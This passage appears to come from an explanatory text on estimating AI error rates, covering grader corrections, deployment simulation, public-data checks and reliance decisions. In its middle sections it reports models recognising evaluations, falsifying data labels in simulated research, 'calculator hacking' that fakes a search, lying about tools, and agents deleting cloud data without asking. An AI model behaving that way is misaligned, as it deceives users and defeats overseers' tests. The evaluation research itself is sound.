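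Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school maths problems made from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. A small language model answered 100 problems at a time. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed about the same width, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%.

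The correlation between versions of a template was about 0.74 in that experiment, so a second version added little information. The correlation between programming tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found a similar spread in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on one test and 1.10 times on another.

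Miller's clustered standard errors estimate the correlation from the sample itself, which works if the sample has many sources but is unreliable if it has few. When Qiu tried a similar method, resampling whole repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Likewise, a sample from a single family doctor can't show how much doctors differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results on other questions or systems and widened the intervals accordingly. They then contained the true score at least 93% of the time for ordinary accuracy scores.

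Turns in the same conversation are not independent either, since a model that misreads a request in its first reply may well go wrong in the next three. Ferdinand M. (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 202 conversations between people and language models. Of the associations that looked statistically significant when every turn was counted separately, 42% were no longer significant after a correction for turns belonging to the same conversation. The conversations came from only five users, so the exact figure may not generalise. Of about 30 recent papers surveyed in the study, 26 made no such correction.

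### What a flag is worth

Suppose the clinic adds a detector that flags 90% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. On the 10,000 letters, it does the following:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 are correct, so the flag precision is about 27%. Of the 9,330 unflagged recommendations, 20 are wrong, or about 0.2%. A clinician who read only the flagged letters would find an error in about one in four, compared with one in fifty if she chose letters at random. Whether that is worth her time depends on how much work the reading takes and how much harm missed errors would cause.

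Suppose the tool improves until only 20 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and the detector stays the same. It flags 18 of the 20 errors and 499 of the 9,980 correct recommendations. Errors have fallen by 90%, but flags have fallen only from 670 to 517, because most of the original 670 were false alarms. The flag precision is now 3.5%. The unflagged recommendations are safer than before, with 2 errors in 9,483.

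If π is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the flag precision is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 0.2% of recommendations are wrong, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18% for half of the flags to be correct. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only two correct flags per 10,000 recommendations.

People often confuse flag precision with the detection rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which even physicians made this mistake when interpreting positive medical test results.

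### Recovering the rate from the flags

A detector that labels every output, such as a language model that a developer uses as a grader, can also help estimate the overall error rate. But the share of outputs the grader marks as wrong can differ from the error rate. In the clinic, the grader marks 6.7% of outputs as wrong, more than three times the true rate.

The flagged outputs consist of detected errors and false alarms, so the flag rate *r* is

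*r* = π*d* + (1 − π)*f*

Solving for π gives

π = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For the clinic, this is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1.7% / 85% = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same form for language models that grade outputs, and notes that *d* must be greater than *f*. Other papers, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), write it in terms of accuracy instead of failures.

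The uncorrected flag rate is too high when the true rate is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *d*) and too low when it is above. This threshold is one third for the clinic's detector. Errors are usually much rarer than that, so the uncorrected flag rate from a grader with these error rates would usually make a system look worse than it is. But a grader that missed most errors and raised few false alarms could make the system look better than it is.

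### When the correction fails

The correction gives the clinic the right rate because *d* and *f* are known exactly. If the false alarm rate were 4%, the same 6.7% flag rate would mean that 3.1% of recommendations were wrong. If it were 6%, the estimate would be 0.8%, and if the clinic believed it to be 7%, the estimate would be negative. The detection rate matters much less here, since changing it to 80% or 100% would move the estimate only to 2.3% or 1.8%.

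To measure *d* and *f*, the clinic needs letters with human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for uncertainty in both. Written in terms of failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + π² *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ ] / (*d* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of outputs that the detector labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of right and wrong outputs with human labels.

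Suppose clinicians label another 600 randomly chosen letters and find 12 wrong recommendations. If they use these labels to correct the flag rate on the 10,000 letters, the 95% margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points. If they ignore the detector and report that 12 of 600 recommendations were wrong, the margin is about 1.1 points, so using the 10,000 machine labels makes the estimate less precise.

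When failures are rare, a grader has to be very accurate to improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected grader gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels without a grader. A grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs needs to be right about 85% of the time if the true rate is 50%, and about 98% of the time if the true rate is 2%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, so whether a grader is accurate enough also depends on the task.

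The correction also assumes that *d* and *f* are the same for the new outputs as for the human-labelled ones. It still works if only the base rate changes. If the tool's error rate rose to 5%, the detector would flag 9.25% of letters, and the formula would correctly return 5%. But suppose family doctors switch to a new referral form that raises the false alarm rate to 8%, while the tool remains wrong 2% of the time. The detector now flags 9.6% of letters. A clinic that still assumed a 5% false alarm rate would estimate that 5.5% of recommendations were wrong, and might withdraw the tool even though its error rate had not changed.

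*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening when the same grader assesses two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

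The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by Youden's *J*, which equals *d* − *f* and is the denominator of the correction. The clinic's detector has a *J* of 0.85, but Mistral Large had only 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the numerator into an error of 11 points. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

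Checking whether *J* differs between models gives some warning, but it isn't enough. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in *J* was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction produced a seemingly reliable estimate that Gemma was 9 points worse.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the machine labels only to adjust them. Let *h* be the error rate according to humans in a labelled sample, *s* the detector's flag rate on the same sample, and *r* its flag rate on all the other outputs. The estimate is

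*h* + λ(*r* − *s*)

In the original version, λ is 1. Suppose clinicians find 15 errors in a sample of 600 letters, a rate of 2.5%, and the detector flags 43 of the same letters, or 7.2%. It flags only 6.7% of the other 10,000 letters, so the sample probably contained a few more errors than usual. The estimate is 2.5% + 6.7% − 7.2%, or 2.0%.

But most of the clinic's flags are false alarms, so a surplus of flags is only weak evidence of a surplus of errors. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. For the clinic, λ should be about 0.25, which gives an estimate of 2.4%. If the detector were useless, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by a number close to zero.

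The table compares approximate 95% margins of error when the true rate is 2%, the detector scores 10,000 letters and clinicians label 600 others.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | ±1.8 points |
| Human labels only | ±1.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.0 points |

PPI++ does only slightly better because the detector raises so many false alarms. With a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the 600 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as 2,000 labels would without the detector. A developer who wants to reduce human labelling of rare failures should therefore work on the false alarm rate first.

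The clinic could get a more precise estimate by choosing which letters to label. It could take 300 flagged and 300 unflagged letters at random, find the error rate in each group, and weight the two rates by the groups' shares of all letters, 6.7% and 93.3%. The margin of error would be about 0.6 points, because half the labels would go to flagged letters, which are more likely to contain errors. That margin is somewhat optimistic, because the 300 unflagged letters might well contain no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate among all unflagged letters could then still be as high as 1%.

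Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the population whose rate the clinic wants to know. Suppose the clinic reused a training collection of 300 wrong and 300 right recommendations. The human-labelled error rate in that collection would be 50% and the flag rate 47.5%, so with λ = 1 the estimate would be 50% + 6.7% − 47.5%, or 9.2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2%, provided the detector's error rates were the same on both sets of letters. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

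Fiedler favours PPI++ with separate labels for each model, and reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found it more precise than Rogan–Gladen. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8. A clinic that can label a fresh random sample should use PPI++ or label by group. Rogan–Gladen suits a clinic that has only old labels and good reason to think the detector's error rates have not changed.

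None of these methods can correct errors in the human labels. If clinicians marked 1% of correct recommendations as wrong, a true rate of 2% would appear as about 3%, and the methods would estimate that 3% instead of the true rate. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree or have some procedure for settling disagreements.

Asking a model grader the same question repeatedly is no substitute for human labels, because a grader that misjudges an answer once will usually misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item in the VerifyBench benchmark ten times. The ratings were so strongly correlated that ten gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty added the equivalent of less than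 a hundredth of an independent rating.

### Reporting rates from model graders

Both Lee and colleagues and Fiedler observe that evaluations often report a model grader's raw results with no correction or interval. Fiedler proposes that a report state whether and how the rate was corrected, whether the human-labelled outputs came from the model being evaluated, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. The report should also give the grader's error rates with intervals. If *J* is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

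Very rare failures are hard to report well even with this information. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as a grader and found that 4.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies promoted or assisted extremism. A false alarm rate of 0.005% would by itself produce about 5 flags per 100,000 replies. To establish that the rate was lower than that, human graders would have to check about 60,000 acceptable replies and find no false alarms. Checking the flagged replies takes far less work and shows how many flags are correct, but it does not reveal the failures the grader missed.

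Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from fixed measurement procedures that "may be imperfect". Such a rate can still show whether a behaviour has become more common from one model to the next, if the grader makes the same mistakes on both. Fiedler's biology results are a reason to check whether it does, using human labels of each model's outputs.

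## Measuring rates in real use

A clinic can sample its own letters, but someone still choosing an AI system usually has only the developer's test results. An error rate can be accurate for a test and still be far from the rate in use.

### Why test rates rarely hold

Developers often choose test cases because they are hard. Suppose the clinic's tool gets 11% of barely legible letters wrong and 1% of the rest. If one letter in ten is barely legible, the overall error rate is 2%. A developer looking for weaknesses might build a test in which half the letters are barely legible, and the error rate on that test would be 6%. To get from the 6% to the 2%, the developer would have to find out how common barely legible letters are in real clinics.

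Failure rates on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which the company warns do not represent average traffic, can differ widely from rates in real use. According to figures from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote hateful content in reply to 5.7% of the hard prompts but in only 0.039% of real conversation turns. For extremism, the rate was higher in real use. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts but failed in 0.0046% of real turns.

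A hard test can also suggest a change that does not occur in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for an August update to ChatGPT, reports tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out unsafe replies. On self-harm, acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the new one. The company found no corresponding increase in bad replies in online experiments and says it will investigate the disparity.

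Models can often recognise a test, and if they then behave differently, rates measured in tests may not match those in real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified 99% to 100% of conversations from standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. But in tests for scheming, where a model might covertly pursue its own aims, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

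This can make a low failure rate almost uninformative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by an outside group, Apollo Research, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included references to being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's behaviour in either direction.

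Even a representative test goes out of date when the model is updated. On the same set of hard prompts about gore, GPT-5.5 Instant failed 39.6% of the time at first, 20.3% after an update in May and 17.3% after another in June. In August, OpenAI was running two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and an older one in its coding tool. A user who looks up the error rate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore needs to know which version was tested.

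Rates also change when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour week by week and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, rather than changes in what users ask.

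### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation estimates a new model's failure rates from conversations that users had with the old one. It has five steps:

1. **Sample conversations.** Pick recent user messages at random and keep each conversation up to and including that message. This part is the prefix.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** Give each prefix to the new model and record its reply.
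3. **Audit the replies.** Search them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and add any to the list.
4. **Freeze the graders.** Fix the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind of misbehaviour, then count the replies it marks. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. **Compare after release.** Apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

Before installing an update, the clinic could similarly run the new version on 1,000 of last month's letters and have a clinician grade the recommendations by fixed rules. It could then compare the error rate with next month's.

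The method uses ordinary requests that do not look like a test, rather than hard ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Freezing the graders matters because a change to their instructions between steps 4 and 5 could create or hide a difference.

Williams and colleagues tried this on 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine other categories that mostly concern deception, such as inventing search results. Their rates describe only part of real use, because the researchers excluded users who had not let OpenAI use their data, business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface.

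### How accurate the forecasts were

For disallowed content, the researchers could compare the simulation with the hard prompts. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses for the hard prompts were on extremism, where no model failed, so the test predicted no change. Also, nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

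The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
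| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates from three releases, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so even a forecast that only roughly distinguished common misbehaviour from rare would have correlated well with them. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

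OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically have a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, using the old rates as the forecast would also have given a median error of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues had publicly registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this "unchanged rate" forecast, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as support). Many rates barely changed between the two models, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat in those cases. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least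 1.5. It therefore seems more useful for warning of large changes than for improving on last month's figures in general.

The researchers report that they registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release, still blind to the outcomes, which they looked at a day later. After looking, they corrected two mistakes in the baselines, and both corrections made the comparison less favourable to their own method.

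### The calculator-hacking error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found the behaviour, so the audit could have warned OpenAI before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

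The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The predicted rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Both sets of replies came from the same model and requests, so a perfect simulation would have given the same rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they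 say they have since fixed.

This diagnosis is encouraging for the method, but a developer can make it only for a model already in use. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI could check its simulation only on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. OpenAI also reported that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much since then. It therefore did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5, the step that gives outsiders a reason to believe the forecasts.

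The simulation is also limited because it regenerates only one reply and stops before the user responds. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who gave ChatGPT an ambiguously worded request for a spreadsheet macro. The macro deleted whole rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user complained about the lost data. A grader who saw only the macro might well have passed it.

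Sheahan used users' reactions to search for failures, and found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This method is good for discovering new kinds of failure, but it cannot measure the overall rate, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to be upset. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of conversation did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

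### Simulating agents

Simulation is harder for agents that edit files and run commands. One task can involve hundreds of such actions, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the response to each action. They then gave a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs. At first, the judge wrongly identified the simulated run as the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only network services.

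In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of this kind for 54,218 coding tasks by its staff. OpenAI counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A monitor flagged at least one such action in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%).

The simulation was also less convincing to these models than the earlier one had been to GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When the researchers excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra improved, but the exclusion would miss tasks in which a model recognised the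 test without saying so in its reasoning.

### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with those in OpenAI's private data.

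The WildChat rates were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. They were less accurate than forecasts from recent private data, but accurate enough to reveal some new problems. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking on the old conversations was similar to its rate in real use.

WildChat worked much less well for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight categories of misalignment, which include these six, so they may have calculated the averages in different ways. A large gap would not be surprising, though, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

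Outsiders also can't see the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders normally use to detect deception. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because graders often need the reasoning to detect uncertainty that the answer leaves out.

An outsider could use WildChat as a rough check on a developer's claims. If a company published a rate of 10 per 100,000 and the estimate from WildChat was 1,000, the company would need to explain the difference. If the estimate was 30, the difference could easily come from the method. It is harder to tell which of two similar models behaves better. Williams and colleagues found that estimates from WildChat correctly identified the better-behaved of two OpenAI models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

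WildChat also lets outsiders put the same requests to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Changing the judge to o3 hardly altered the ranking, but this does little to answer the concern because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

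Outsiders cannot check whether WildChat predicts real rates, because doing so requires private data. OpenAI made the comparison only for its own models. WildChat's conversations were originally with ChatGPT, so they may be less representative of how people use other companies' products.

### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Yet a service that handled a billion messages a week would produce 5,000 cases in that time.

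One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this with weights, as the clinic did when it labelled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged letters. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test. A prompt that produced a safe reply in the test can still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The paper estimates this chance, *p*, for each prompt, either from many sampled replies or from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

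They then convert each *p* into a score:

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*)

For many distributions, the highest scores rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in the rarity of the prompts. The researchers fit a straight line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose that in a test of a few thousand prompts, one in 10 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 100 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The score rises by about 0.41 between these two points. If it keeps rising at that pace, the chances are as follows:

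| One prompt in | Has at least this chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% |

A test that drew one reply per prompt would probably have found no harmful replies. But among a million prompts, the developer should expect to find one for which about one in six replies would be harmful.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data, and on future prompts coming from the same population as the test prompts. A new group of users with unusual requests, or a new tool that allows different failures, could invalidate it.

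### Why published rates cannot be ranked

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". It does not define a hallucination or specify whether the percentages are of claims, answers or tasks. Elsewhere it describes a test of false claims about a model's own capabilities, on which Astra did three times better than Sol. This may well be the same test, since 12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2. If so, the figures concern statements such as "I can send that email for you" and are little evidence of how often Astra gets medical or historical facts wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported simply that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%.

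Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on its own benchmark. Its announcement does not give the denominator. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 37 wrong and declines to answer 3. Its rate is 37% if the denominator is all 100 questions, but 92.5% if it is the 40 the model did not answer correctly. The second figure measures how often the model guesses when it does not know the answer, rather than how often a user will receive a wrong answer.

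*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) found a significant problem in 45% of answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. An answer could have a significant problem without being false, for example if it attributed a true statement to the wrong source. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

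The table sets these figures beside two that OpenAI obtained from simulated use.

| Rate | What counts | Denominator | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (Astra), 12.2% (Sol) | "Hallucination", possibly false claims about the model's own capabilities | Not stated | An internal OpenAI test |
| 51% (Astra), 92% (Sol) | "Hallucination", not defined in the announcement | Not stated | Artificial Analysis's test questions |
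| 45% (four assistants) | At least one significant problem, including poor sourcing | Answers | Questions about the news in 2025 |
| 0.0086% (Sol) | Replies a grader would mark as harassment | Conversation turns | Simulated ChatGPT conversations |
| 0.063% (Astra) | Severe actions flagged by a monitor | Tasks | Simulated coding work by OpenAI staff |

No two rows count the same thing over the same population, so they don't show that Astra is ten times as reliable as the assistants the broadcasters tested, or that harassment is a smaller problem than poor sourcing. Astra's own rates range from 0.063% to 51%.

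Comparisons within a row are safer because both models were given the same test, but they still do not give a general measure of improvement. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's test and just over half of Sol's on Artificial Analysis's. Astra also made substantially fewer errors than Sol when OpenAI compared them on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

To rank two triage tools, a clinic would have to run both on the same sample of its own letters and grade the recommendations by the same rules.

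## How a rate should change the decision to rely

A user should check a recommendation when acting on it unchecked would cost more, on average, than the check. Suppose *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of a check that always finds an error. Accepting the recommendation costs *pL* on average and checking it costs *c*, so checking is worthwhile if

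*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*

Whether an error rate is too high depends on how bad it is to act on an error compared with the burden of checking. If acting on an error is 100 times as bad as doing a check, the threshold is 1%, so the clinic's 2% is too high for anyone to accept the recommendations unchecked. If it is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and 2% is low enough to accept them unchecked.

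If a check costs 1 and acting on an error costs 100, checking nothing costs 20,000, because the clinic acts on all 200 errors. Checking all the recommendations costs 10,000. Checking only the 670 that the detector flags, 180 of which are wrong, costs 2,670, which is 670 for the checks plus 2,000 for the 20 errors the detector misses. The detector is useful because it divides the recommendations into a group with a 27% chance of error and a group with a 0.2% chance, and the 1% threshold lies between them.

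The best policy changes with the loss:

| Loss from an acted-on error | Check nothing | Check flagged | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 710 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2,670 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 20,670 | 10,000 |

Checking only the flagged recommendations is the best policy if the loss from an error is between about 3.7 and 467. That range is wide, so the clinic can choose the right policy with only a rough estimate of the loss.

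In practice, checks miss some errors, and a check that catches a share *q* of them is worthwhile only if *pqL* > *c*. If the loss per error is 100 and clinicians catch half of the errors they read, checking only the flagged letters costs 11,670, while checking everything costs 20,000, the same as checking nothing. Checks can also introduce errors. If clinicians catch every error but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct recommendations they read, at a loss of 100 each, checking everything costs 29,600, more than checking nothing. Checking only the flagged letters costs 3,650.

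### The user's own skill

The clinician can catch an error by the tool only if she gets that letter right herself, and her overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often that happens. Suppose she would get 340 of the 10,000 letters wrong on her own, more than the tool's 200. If the tool also gets only 20 of those 340 wrong, she could correct its other 180 errors. A colleague who also gets 340 wrong, including all 200 that the tool gets wrong, could correct none of the tool's errors.

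*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a benchmark. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. It leaves out cases where the two agree, because the person would have given the same answer anyway. The first clinician disagrees with the tool on 500 letters, and the tool is right about 320 of them.

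Suppose 200 of these disagreements concern rare diseases, and the clinician is right about 150 of those but only 30 of the other 300. A rational decision-maker who knew this would follow the clinician on rare diseases and the tool on everything else. This would produce 100 errors: 50 on rare diseases, 30 on the rest, and 20 in cases that the clinician and the tool both get wrong. Guo and colleagues call this performance the rational benchmark. Their rational baseline is the better of always following the tool and always following the person, which here means 200 errors. Working together can therefore prevent at most 100 of those errors, and Guo and colleagues measure losses as a share of that gain.

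A person can fall short of the benchmark in two ways. If the clinician always follows the tool, her reliance level is 100% instead of the ideal 60%, and she makes 200 errors. She loses the whole gain, which Guo and colleagues count as reliance loss. If she follows the tool in 60% of disagreements but chooses them at random, her reliance level is ideal, yet she makes about 256 errors because she follows the tool on the wrong letters. This is discrimination loss. It would help to tell her that the tool does badly on rare diseases, whereas telling her to trust it more or less would do little.

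The benchmark also avoids the problem of judging reliance by outcomes. In the example, the rational decision-maker sides with the tool in 30 disagreements where it is wrong and overrules it in 50 where it is right. The usual definitions would count the 30 as overreliance and the 50 as underreliance, even though she made the best use of what she knew.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test and found that participants followed the AI more often than the benchmark did, but lost very little by doing so. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. The original researchers had suspected that overreliance was the reason explanations did not help. In another experiment, on recognising fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have done almost as well as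 an ideal choice between their answers.

The main calculation favors the rational decision-maker because she learns from the same data used to score her. If every case is unique, she in effect knows the answers, which exaggerates how much real people lose. Guo and colleagues report that a coarser calculation, which groups similar cases, supported their conclusions.

### Rejecting and deferring

A system can apply the cost rule itself. Under the reject rule that C. K. Chow developed for machines that read printed characters, a classifier withholds its answer if its estimated chance of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The tool in the calibration example gives 8,000 recommendations a confidence score of 99% and gets 40 of them wrong. With a threshold of 1%, it would answer only those 8,000 and leave 2,000 letters to the clinicians. The total cost would be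 6,000, which is lower than the cost of checking everything but higher than the cost of using the detector.

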